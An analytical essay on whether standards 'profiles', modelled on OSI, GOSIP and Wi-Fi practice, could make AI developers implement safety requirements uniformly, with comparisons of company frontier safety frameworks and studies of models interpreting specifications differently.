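# Profiles of AI safety standards: can a fixed selection of options, tests and disclosures make developers implement the same requirements?

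## What a profile of a standard is, and what it would mean for AI safety

In standards work, a profile is a named document that specifies which options, values and subsets of one or more broader standards an implementer must use for a stated purpose. It removes some of the many choices that allow two manufacturers to comply with the same broad standard and still make products that behave differently. International standards bodies and the British and American governments wrote profiles in the 1980s and 1990s so that computers from different makers could exchange mail and files over a network.

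AI safety standards can also leave room for different implementations. A standard might require a developer to make its model refuse harmful requests, and to test that it does, without specifying the test or defining "harmful". Two developers could then claim to meet the same standard and release models that treat the same request differently. A profile for AI safety would try to prevent such differences by using the network engineers' method.

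### Why broad standards contain options

The simplest reason standards contain options is that one standard has to serve many users. In TR 10000-1, a technical report that sets out the theory of profiles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) trace options to the variety of applications that the writers of a standard expect (ISO/IEC, 1997). The largest case was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of international standards for communication between computers. ISO and CCITT, the international committee of telephone and telegraph operators, began work on it in the late 1970s. OSI divides communication into seven layers, from signalling at the bottom to applications such as electronic mail at the top. An article on government purchasing in a June 1988 newsletter, the European Commission's *Formal Description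 of OSI Standards* (1988), blamed the range of users, applications and network types for a "complex proliferation" of subsets, classes and options across those layers.

Options also come from disagreement, because a committee that needs its members' votes can often end a dispute most easily by permitting what each side wants. In the early 1980s Committee 802, which wrote standards for local networks, was split between supporters of Ethernet, where a station transmits when it detects no other transmission on the cable, and supporters of token passing, where a station waits for its turn. History of Computer Communications reports that Ethernet's supporters complained that their standard had to wait for a parallel one for token passing, and that doubters predicted the committee's 400-page draft of October 1981 would fail because it had too many details and too many options. Ten years later the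 American government's network profile, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), still listed Ethernet's method beside two kinds of token network.

Some of OSI's designers wanted virtual circuits, which set up a connection before any data moves, much like a telephone call. Others wanted datagrams, packets that travel separately. The Internet pioneer Vint Cerf recalled, in History of Computer Communications, that a leading OSI architect told him in 1977 that he would start with circuits, because he could sell nothing else, and add datagrams later. OSI ended up with both. The split between telephone companies and computer makers also affected X.400, the OSI standard for electronic mail. According to a textbook chapter, Packetizer's *Organizational matters*, CCITT's text required a transport method that amounted to the telephone companies' kind of network, while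 ISO's text allowed much more choice. An implementer could therefore satisfy ISO's version with a product that CCITT's version ruled out.

### Two compliant products that cannot connect

Wi-Fi is an everyday example. When the engineering society IEEE (1997) published 802.11, its standard for wireless local networks, it included three ways of carrying the signal, one by infrared light and two by radio in the same 2.4 GHz band. The two radio methods were the ones the American communications regulator had allowed for unlicensed devices in 1985, as the standard's chief technical editor recounts (Ennis (2023), in *Wi-Fi Past Present Future*).

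The methods' signals have little in common. A card that uses direct sequence replaces each bit with a pattern of eleven shorter pulses and stays on one channel. A card that uses frequency hopping jumps among 79 narrow channels in a set order. The preamble that opens each transmission is 144 bits long for direct sequence and 80 for hopping, according to Kopp (1998), *Wireless Networking Matures*. If a buyer in 1998 had put a direct-sequence card in a laptop and a hopping base station on the office wall, the laptop would have found no network, even though both makers had followed the standard. To pick up a hopping signal, a receiver has to match the transmitter's jumps in frequency and time, as *A New Standard for Wireless Communications*, an article in the trade magazine EC&M, explains, and a direct-sequence card does not jump.

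In 1999 a group of manufacturers, later the Wi-Fi Alliance, settled on direct sequence alone. This selection served as a profile, whether or not anyone called it that. The group began to certify products by testing each against equipment from several vendors, and in April 2000 the first certificates went to sixteen products from eight manufacturers.

Some options affect security without affecting whether devices can connect. Encryption in 802.11 was also optional, and Kopp notes that it was off by default. Two offices could both have working networks built from compliant equipment, while someone nearby could read email sent over only one of them. Kopp advised buyers to demand proof of the specific features they needed, or to test the equipment themselves.

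### The terms, and the profiles that governments wrote

A *base standard* is the broad specification from which a profile selects. ISO/IEC's definition is narrower, covering only approved international standards and the recommendations of CCITT's successor. An *option* is something a base standard permits but does not require, such as encryption in 802.11. A *parameter* is a value that a base standard leaves to be set. According to InformIT's *Overview of the IEEE 802.11 Standard*, compliant wireless products from different vendors interoperate, but even those with the same kind of radio need matching settings.

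ISO/IEC defines a *profile* as a set of one or more base standards together with, where applicable, the "chosen classes, conforming subsets, options and parameters" that are necessary "to accomplish a particular function". A class is a named grade of a protocol, and a protocol is the set of rules by which two machines communicate. The function can be interoperability, meaning that systems can exchange information and use it, but the definition does not require that. A profile may only narrow its base standards, never contradict them, so a product that conforms to the profile also conforms to the base standards. A product can conform to the base standards and still fail the profile. For example, a frequency-hopping card conforms to 802.11 but would fail a profile that required direct sequence.

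*Conformance* means meeting every requirement of a specification that applies to the product. Which requirements apply depends partly on what the supplier has chosen to build. For example, the requirements for optional encryption apply only if the supplier includes it. A tester therefore needs to know the supplier's choices before testing begins. The supplier provides them in a *conformance statement* (ISO's term is Implementation Conformance Statement), which lists the capabilities and options the supplier claims to have implemented.

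ISO and IEC published their agreed profiles in documents called International Standardized Profiles (ISPs), each of which describes one or more profiles in a common format. One ISP, whose British edition is BSI's *BS EN ISP 11188-1:1997* (1997), covers requirements common to OSI's upper layers. Its annexes list the profile's requirements and include a blank conformance statement for suppliers to fill in.

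UK-GOSIP, the British Government OSI Profile, came from the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency, which advised departments on buying computers. It told departments and suppliers which OSI protocols to use for data processing and office work. Tech Monitor, reporting on the fourth version, repeated an industry joke about how many OSI standards there were to choose from.

An inter-agency group wrote US-GOSIP, the American counterpart, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for it when they bought network products with the functions it covered, though OSI never displaced the Internet's own protocols. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) says the government needed such a document because OSI standards "allow many potential options and choices, some of which are incompatible".

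### Carrying the idea over to AI safety

An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests for an AI model, with the rules for running and scoring them. A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. *Safety behaviour* is what a deployed AI system does when a safety requirement applies, as distinct from what its developer documents. If a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, the safety behaviour is its reply, which could be a refusal, a warning that names the products, or full instructions.

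The proposal is to give each part of a network profile a counterpart.

| Network profile | AI safety profile |
|---|---|
| Base standard, such as 802.11 | A broad AI safety standard |
| Option, such as encryption | A safeguard the standard permits but does not require, such as monitoring for misuse after release |
| Parameter, such as a radio channel | A threshold, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse |
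| Conformance tests | Evaluation suite |
| Conformance statement | Model card |
| Products that work together in use | Systems with the same safety behaviour |

Under a hypothetical clause, a developer "shall ensure that its model refuses requests for help with serious harm". A profile could list the kinds of harm, make monitoring compulsory, name the evaluation suite and set the pass mark at 98 per cent. The developer would then declare in the model card, item by item, what it had done. This declaration would be stricter than a free-prose description of the model, so the card would need a fixed form.

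The comparison holds less well for the last row of the table. Customers notice a mismatch between two radio cards as soon as they switch them on, and their annoyance gives both makers a reason to fix it. Two chatbots that answer the question about cleaners differently both still work, and the users of one may never see the other. Optional encryption is the closer precedent, because the products worked despite differences in protection that buyers had to look for.

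Network protocols were also easier to test than AI behaviour. Conformance to OSI relates mainly to "the bits on the line" (Packetizer's *What has not been covered*, another chapter of the same textbook), and a tester can record those bits and compare them with the specification. A duty to refuse harmful requests applies to anything a user might type, so an evaluation suite can test only a sample of requests, and someone has to judge whether each reply counts as a refusal.

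A profile might therefore make documents uniform without making developers implement the same requirements. Every developer could fill in the same model card under the same headings and declare the same options, which would let buyers and regulators compare products line by line. But two developers can both write "refuses requests for help with serious harm" and mean different things by it.

A profile could also require every developer to run the same test suite under the same settings. This is stronger evidence that their models behave alike, but models that pass can still differ. Suppose the suite holds 1,000 harmful requests and the pass mark is 980 refusals. Two models that each refuse exactly 980 both pass, and each answers 20. If those two sets of 20 do not overlap, the models differ on 40 of the 1,000 requests. The score alone also puts no limit on how much they differ on requests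 outside the suite, including harmless ones that one model refuses and the other answers.

The remaining level is uniform behaviour, which is the one that matters to the person typing the question. Experience with networks gives some reason to doubt that documents and tests alone can achieve it. Packetizer's chapter describes a persistent worry that systems from different vendors would fail to work together even though they all claimed to conform to the same standard. It attributes the problem both to options and to mistakes in interpreting and implementing the standards. A profile that removed every option would not remove those mistakes. NIST accordingly distinguished two kinds of test in US-GOSIP. A conformance test checks a product against the text of a specification, while an interoperability test recreates the setting in which people will use the product. The Wi-Fi manufacturers also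 tested each device with other vendors' equipment.

The network engineers could check whether two machines behaved compatibly by connecting them, but AI developers have no such check because their models seldom need to work with one another. The case for a safety profile therefore depends on whether developers who complete the same conformance statement and run the same tests will produce systems that behave the same way when a safety requirement applies. Two chatbots may safely phrase a warning about bleach differently, but if one warns and the other supplies a recipe, the profile has not made their developers implement the same requirement.

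## Finding where a safety standard can be read in different ways

A profile can fix only the choices its writers have found. Their first task is to go through the base standard clause by clause and list every place where two developers could do different things and both claim to comply. Each entry records the *divergent readings* of a requirement, meaning two or more interpretations that a developer can defend from the text but that lead to different behaviour. A good entry also includes a case where the readings give different results. For the word "harmful", this might be a request for a convincing phishing email, which falls under one developer's definition but not another's.

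The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a useful text to try this on because every signatory accepted the same wording, although they are a voluntary pledge and much shorter than a standard. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it will assess and respond to severe risks. Twelve had done so by December 2025. Some laws now require such a framework.

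Even the promise to publish a framework can be read in different ways. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, and separately mentions that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories as having broken the promise, apparently including IBM and Samsung.

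### Five sources of divergence

Explicit options are the easiest to find, because drafters mark them with words like "may" and "or". The radio methods in 802.11 were options of this kind. The Seoul text has few, but it refers to the risks of "a model or system", which a company could read as permission to test either the model alone or the product built around it. A profile's writers remove such a choice by selecting one of the alternatives, without adding anything new.

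Standards also leave parameters unset. Seoul signatories must define thresholds above which they would find a risk intolerable, but the commitments contain no numbers. A profile can also supply a number by selection, because the base standard leaves room for one, but justifying the number is harder. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. They calculate expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attacks in a year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the product with AI minus the product without it. They worked through an illustrative example for cyberattacks, using public data and their own estimates, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

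Undefined terms are a third source of different readings. The commitments concern "severe" risks that a company has not "adequately mitigated", but define neither term. If another standard contains a suitable definition, a profile can refer to it, because ISO/IEC allows a profile to draw on several base standards. Otherwise the profile's writers have to write one. A list of severe harms, for example, would add something the commitments don't contain, even if every item fits the ordinary meaning of "severe".

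Some clauses leave the judgement to the developer. Signatories of the Seoul text promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Although a developer can be wrong about what "severe" means, it can hardly be wrong about what it considers appropriate. A profile could replace this judgement with a rule, such as a test every three months during training. This would add a requirement, but a developer who followed it would still comply with the Seoul text, because a company could consider that schedule appropriate.

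Omissions are the hardest source of different readings to spot, because there is no ambiguous wording to point to. The commitments do not specify how skilled an attacker a company should imagine, or how many times a tester should try to get a harmful answer. The companies' own thresholds often have the same gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can "automate attacks", where the reader cannot tell whether a novice or an expert is using it. Only a new requirement can fill such a gap, and a profile that adds many new requirements has become a separate standard.

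Close reading will miss some ambiguities, particularly if the readers also wrote the text. Software can help find them. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy. Two human experts then checked each one against the policy and agreed with each other about 85 per cent of the time. One clause requires returned items to be in original condition with tags attached, seals intact and the manufacturer's packaging. It is unclear whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund. A search for words like "acceptable" would have missed this clause because it contains no obviously vague word.

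### Twelve frameworks from one pledge

Much of the content of companies' frameworks consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the company applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, but only nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities.

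*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, compares the same twelve companies in more detail. It scores each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of two researchers scored each criterion first, and two more then reviewed every score for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

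These totals measure distance from an ideal, so two companies with the same low score might agree completely or not at all. Differences on single points are more useful to a profile's writers. For example, companies have applied the Seoul phrase "as appropriate, before and during training" differently. Naver commits to an evaluation every three months, or whenever performance grows sixfold. Anthropic tied its evaluations to both fixed intervals and the computing power used. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion because they do not commit to a regular schedule.

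The meaning of "severe" varies just as widely. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher for casualties and a hundred times higher for damage. Most companies give no figure. Stelling and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift" as a typical threshold, with "meaningful" left undefined.

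Several frameworks describe nearly the same danger, a model that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but they differ on who is being helped and what the help is compared with. The table uses the wording that METR reproduces.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | Baseline in the threshold's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None |
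| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | None |
| Microsoft ("High") | Experts with new threats, or people with some scientific education with known ones | None |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Meta's framework applies when a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. A new model that gives novices as much help as a rival's model already on the market could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

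Thresholds for cyberattacks differ even more clearly. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if criminals already have ordinary software that does as much damage. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0 of February 2026, although the company still runs the evaluations, as Anterola and colleagues note.

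The companies' lists of risks overlap but are not the same. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and most do not explain why they left others out. Meta covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and misaligned models. Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It says it left out self-replicating AI because research on the danger is still immature.

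Scores vary even more on safeguards, ranging from 0 to 74 per cent for measures against model theft. Amazon spends nearly three pages on these measures and names its encryption standards, while xAI writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users' attempts to bypass the model's refusals.

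Even people who compare frameworks read them differently. METR leaves xAI off its list of companies with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 50 per cent on commitments to halt, which puts it among the four best, based on its statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The two teams may have defined the category slightly differently, but a regulator would have the same difficulty deciding what belongs in it.

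The frameworks cannot all be readings of the Seoul text, because Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The comparison does show that all twelve are compatible with the text. The frameworks also change. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has moved from version 2.2, which both comparisons used, to version 3.4. Similarities and differences in wording also do not prove how companies behave. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results.

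### Experiments with ambiguous rules

Laboratory tests measure behaviour more directly, because researchers can hold the text constant and compare how different models behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should respond. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a user asking for one paragraph that promises a company's board, without caveats, that a project will halve its costs. Twelve models from four companies answered. The researchers rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and counted a request as high-disagreement when the standard deviation of the ratings reached 1.5.

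Five of the twelve were OpenAI models that the company had trained to follow the same Model Spec. They disagreed strongly on about 26,000 requests, even after the researchers had removed many similar ones. Three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, decided by majority vote whether the answers to a sample of 1,000 of these requests complied with the Model Spec. OpenAI's judge, o3, was also one of the five models. All five answers passed in 17.9 per cent of the sample. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. Both responses comply with the Model Spec, though they gave the user very different help.

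In another 5.1 per cent of the sample, all five models failed, compared with 1.1 per cent for requests chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to principles that contradict each other, so that any answer breaks one of them. The requests were designed to provoke conflict, so the percentages don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The five models also differ in size and training, so the Model Spec may not be the only cause of their disagreement.

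The judges also disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict on between 68 and 77 per cent of 5,000 answers. In one case, a parent had asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The text could be cited both for passing this answer and for failing it. OpenAI's o3 passed it after finding no false statement, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy.

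In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed from law to measure how much interpretations of the same rule differ. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and used five open models to judge whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five verdicts were not unanimous in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85 per cent.

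He and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they gave every judge the same instruction on how to interpret a rule, such as to read it narrowly or in light of its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, but the instructions that worked differed from rule to rule. Second, they had a model rewrite the rules. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of interpreters who reach each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. In this test, the interpreters were a single model reading each rule in twelve different ways. Small edits to five difficult rules reduced the entropy from 0.27–0.41 to below 0.1.

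A profile's writers should look closely at how the edits increased agreement among interpreters. One rule began as a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery and ended as a duty not to "promote or condone" them. Read strictly, the first version is violated by a soup recipe, because the recipe doesn't oppose either practice, but the same recipe satisfies the second. The interpreters agreed more because the duty had become less demanding. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that a clarification can easily alter a requirement without readers noticing.

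The returns-policy experiment shows how widely models' decisions can differ. Borkakoty and colleagues wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depends on an ambiguity in Amazon's policy, paired each with ten simulated customers, and had four models handle the 400 cases. A case could end in seven ways, including a full refund, a refusal or a referral to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2 per cent of cases, and all four reached different outcomes in 13.3 per cent.

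Not all of this disagreement comes from stable differences in how the models read the policy. When the researchers ran the same model again on the same case, its outcomes matched between 29 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some of that variation arose because the simulated customer also behaved differently from run to run. GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome in 69.5 per cent of repeat runs and GPT-5 in 34.2 per cent, but the two models' outcomes matched each other in only 21.1 per cent of cases. Although these two models share a developer, pairs from different developers matched slightly more often, at 26.7 per cent.

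When the researchers added a version of the policy that resolved the ambiguities, the models' adherence scores rose by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Explaining what the policy meant worked better than dictating the result of each case. But the researchers did not report whether the four models' decisions converged, as a profile would need them to.

All but one of the models in the three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may read more consistently. But weak models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Borkakoty and colleagues asked two people which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests, the two people disagreed about as much as the models had.

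### When the difference is deliberate

A developer could object that there are good reasons for much of this variety. He and colleagues point out that legislators often leave a law ambiguous on purpose, because members who would reject each other's preferred meaning can all vote for a text that allows several. Loose wording can also help when nobody can predict the future. Microsoft makes this argument for its own framework, which describes thresholds in words because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

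The same capability can also be more dangerous in one product than in another. The risk model that Anterola and colleagues use multiplies the harm from a capability by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the AI model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the AI model through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted customers can, and potentially higher if anyone can download and modify the weights. One threshold for all three would be too strict for some or too lax for others. The network profiles made similar allowances. US-GOSIP let agencies buy other protocols alongside OSI and let agency heads grant waivers, and Cerf and Mills doubted that any single set of protocols could meet every networking need.

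A profile can also fix a choice too early. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores to decide when a model is dangerous, while most other companies rely on descriptions. Nobody yet knows which method works better, and a profile that required either one in 2024 would have ended the chance to compare them in practice.

The frameworks only partly support this argument. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. So variety did produce better ideas, but most companies had not adopted them. Companies also struggle to learn from differences that nobody can see. If two companies both report that a risk was "acceptable" and neither gives a number, one can learn very little from an accident at the other.

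Differences between companies' standards can also lower them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company is free to exceed.

It therefore makes sense to record a reason beside each entry on the list of divergent readings. One test is whether the difference would remain if both developers sold the same product to the same users. A chatbot for children and a tool for professional chemists can reasonably use different lists of harms. But if two general-purpose chatbots with the same customers use different lists, it is because the standard's wording allowed it.

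### One clause, 144 readings

The following clause is invented, but its wording is typical:

> The developer shall test whether the model assists with seriously harmful requests, and release it only if the rate is acceptably low.

This requirement leaves at least five choices open, even though it has a "shall", a test and a condition for release, and contains no explicit options. The table gives a few plausible answers for each choice.

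| Open choice | Plausible answers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms are serious | Weapons of mass destruction; those plus cyberattacks; those plus fraud, child abuse and self-harm | 3 | Undefined term |
| What "the model" is | The bare model; the product with its filters and instructions | 2 | Undefined term |
| Who decides that an answer "assists" | Human reviewers; a keyword program; the developer's own AI model; another company's AI model | 4 | Silence |
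| How many attempts count | One per request; ten, where a single harmful answer counts | 2 | Silence |
| What rate is acceptable | 5 per cent; 1 per cent; 0.1 per cent | 3 | Unset parameter, left to the developer |

Any answer can go with any other, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 144 ways to conform. Developers differ on such points in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that organisations use different threat models, numbers of attempts and judges in their safety tests, and that this makes their models difficult to compare.

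The number of attempts tested per request can change whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at a harmful request. With one attempt per request, the expected rate is 0.5 per cent, and a developer with a 1 per cent limit releases the model. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and a developer with the same limit doesn't release it. This calculation assumes that every request is equally risky and every attempt is independent. Harmful answers tend to cluster on particular requests, which would make the gap smaller. The choice of scorer can also change the rate.

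Some of the 144 combinations would lead to the same decision about a given model, so fewer than 144 differ in practice. But the count also leaves out possible readings, because the acceptable rate could be any number and the clause doesn't specify which requests to use or in which languages.

A profile that only selected, in ISO/IEC's sense, could set the acceptable rate, because the rate is a parameter. This would leave 48 readings. If the profile's writers could also cite a list of serious harms from an existing standard, 16 readings would remain. To remove the remaining ambiguity, they would have to write their own rules on which version of the system to test, who scores the answers and how many attempts to make.

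## Writing the profile: which options to require, forbid or leave open

Once a profile's writers have listed the divergent readings, they have to decide what to do about each one. Leaving some in place would defeat the profile's purpose, but others are harmless, and ruling them out would only add work. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (1997), the technical report that defines a profile (TR 10000-1), sets out a procedure for these decisions. ISO and IEC wrote it for networks and operating systems, but few of its rules depend on the technology.

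### Purpose, scenario and exact editions

A profile begins with a short statement of its purpose and the user requirements it satisfies, because every later decision depends on that statement. Writers who want any two offices to be able to exchange mail must fix different things from writers who want a program to move from one maker's computer to another's. The purpose of an AI profile might be to ensure that any two general-purpose chatbots that conform to it treat a request for help with serious harm in the same way. "Safe AI" would be too vague a purpose, because nobody could use it to decide whether a particular option matters.

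Next the writers describe the scenario in which the profile applies, with a diagram if possible. For a chatbot, the diagram would show the AI model, the developer's standing instructions to it, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the place where the user types. Drawing it would help the writers notice that "the model" in a safety standard could mean the AI model alone or everything in the diagram.

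They then identify the exact texts from which the profile selects, including any amendments and corrections that could affect the profile's purpose, because standards change while keeping the same name. US-GOSIP specified electronic mail according to CCITT's 1984 recommendations. For X.25, a standard for connecting to packet networks, NIST pointed to a federal rule that required the 1984 edition until 1 January 1993 and added items from the 1988 edition after that. A supplier could work out which text applied to a contract in any given year.

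NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, shows why AI profiles need the same care. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the institute is revising the framework, and the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A profile that relied on one of those passages and cited the framework without a version number would change in meaning when the new version came out.

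The rest of the profile covers each base standard in turn. It specifies the options and values to use, lists the options left open, and refers to any conformance tests. ISO/IEC also asks the writers to record their reasons in an annex, and to refer to the base standards instead of copying them. Two profiles that use a base standard in the same way must use identical wording, so that readers don't infer a difference the writers didn't intend.

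### What a profile may change

Each requirement in a base standard is mandatory, optional or conditional (applying only in stated circumstances). ISO/IEC limits what a profile may do with each kind. The examples in this table are invented.

| In the base standard | In the profile | Example for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Mandatory | Every developer must still test before release |
| Optional | Optional | Developers may keep test records in any file format |
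| Optional | Mandatory | Developers must monitor for misuse after release |
| Optional | Conditional | Developers must monitor for misuse if the product has over a million users |
| Optional | Out of scope | A profile for text-only chatbots ignores an option for labelling images |
| Optional | Prohibited | Developers may not offer customers a setting that switches off refusals |
| Conditional | Settled, if the profile's scenario settles the condition; otherwise still conditional | A duty to protect children, "if children may use the product", becomes mandatory in a profile for school chatbots |

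A profile can't make a mandatory requirement optional, even if the requirement is awkward for some products. Anyone who wants to weaken the requirement has to persuade the committee that is responsible for the base standard.

A product that includes an "out of scope" feature can still conform to a profile, but one that includes a "prohibited" feature cannot. ISO/IEC advises writers to prohibit an option only "when really necessary", and often prefers to put it out of scope. This is sensible for networks, where an unused feature seldom disrupts the machine at the other end. An AI safety profile would probably need more prohibitions, because a single extra feature, such as a setting that switches off refusals, can make a product fail a requirement it would otherwise meet.

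### Conformance in one direction

Because of these rules, every product that conforms to the profile also conforms to the base standard. Making an option mandatory excludes products that lack it, and prohibiting an option excludes products that use it. Leaving an option open excludes no products, and no permitted change can admit a product that doesn't conform to the base standard. But a profile usually excludes some products that do conform to the base standard, as the example of the frequency-hopping card showed.

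P ⊆ B guarantees very little on its own, because a profile that closed no options would satisfy it, with P equal to B. The more important property is how much the products in P can still differ from each other. Two profiles of the same standard can also have hardly any products in common. If one required direct sequence and another required frequency hopping, no card with a single kind of radio could conform to both.

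ISO/IEC therefore requires a profile to restrict options "to the extent necessary to maximise the probability of achieving the objective", but lets it keep those that don't affect the objective. The chatbot profile can leave an option open if two products that choose differently will still treat a harmful request the same way. It can leave open the file format of test records, but not the choice between two lists of serious harms, because one product would refuse a request that the other answers.

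### When the base standard lacks something

Sometimes the purpose requires something that no base standard covers, which ISO/IEC calls a gap. It gives the writers three possible responses, which they can combine:

- They can postpone the profile and ask the responsible committee to amend the base standard or write a new one.
- They can narrow the profile's scope to what the existing standards cover.
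- They can publish the profile with a clear description of what is missing, and if possible point to examples of specifications that a user may choose to adopt.

None of these responses lets the writers make up the missing requirement. The third produces a profile quickly, but one developer can still adopt the suggested specification while another ignores it. Narrowing the scope avoids a false promise but may leave out what users wanted. Only the first response produces a common requirement, and it can take years.

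ISO/IEC also limits which documents a profile can make binding. An International Standardized Profile may normally require conformance only to international standards, ITU-T recommendations and other such profiles, though separate guidelines allow for exceptions. It may require conformance to a technical report only if no standard covers the matter, the writers justify the choice, the responsible committee agrees and the national members approve it in a ballot. It can cite a national standard only as information, and ISO/IEC lists "safety requirements" among the matters that may need such a reference.

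This would be a serious obstacle for an AI safety profile. The most detailed texts on dangerous capabilities include companies' own policies and guidance from individual governments, neither of which would normally qualify. A national government writing its own profile could be less strict, as the American government was. US-GOSIP drew first on agreements from a NIST workshop, where suppliers and users had settled how to implement the OSI standards. Where those agreements were incomplete, it could use international standards and their drafts, then American, federal or military standards. NIST called sources outside the international process undesirable and promised to replace them when suitable international ones appeared.

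Some gaps remained, however. The entire security section of US-GOSIP version 2 was optional, and NIST described it as a placeholder for future specifications.

### The choice that US-GOSIP made

A federal agency around 1990 might have had hundreds of separate information systems from almost every vendor. Boland (1991) explained in *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile Users' Guide, Version 2* that US-GOSIP gave buyers one common set of requirements, so they did not each have to study "a plethora of complicated standards". US-GOSIP did this by selecting a small number of protocols from each of OSI's seven layers.

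The most important selections were in two middle layers. One was the network layer, which carries data between computers across the networks that connect them. For this layer, US-GOSIP required the connectionless network protocol, which sends data as separate datagrams, each with its full destination address. Datagrams can therefore go missing or arrive in the wrong order.

The transport layer runs on the two computers at either end and can repair this damage. OSI offered five classes of transport protocol. Class 0 relies on the network to deliver everything correctly. Class 4, which US-GOSIP required, is designed for networks that may fail. It numbers the pieces of data, checks them for errors and resends any that the receiver does not acknowledge. A computer with only class 0 could not exchange data with one that had only class 4, even though OSI permitted both.

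The two selections depend on each other. Class 4 works over a network that loses packets, but class 0 needs a reliable connection underneath it. Fixing the network protocol and leaving the transport class open would have achieved little, because NIST wanted a single method for both routing and reliable transfer. With that, any two government computers could exchange data over many kinds of physical network.

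The profile left other choices open. Agencies could buy any of six underlying network technologies, because the technologies differed in cost and performance, and the connectionless protocol ran over all of them. Agencies also chose the applications they needed, such as mail or file transfer. Some requirements were conditional. For example, a product needed class 0 only if it had to connect to public mail systems.

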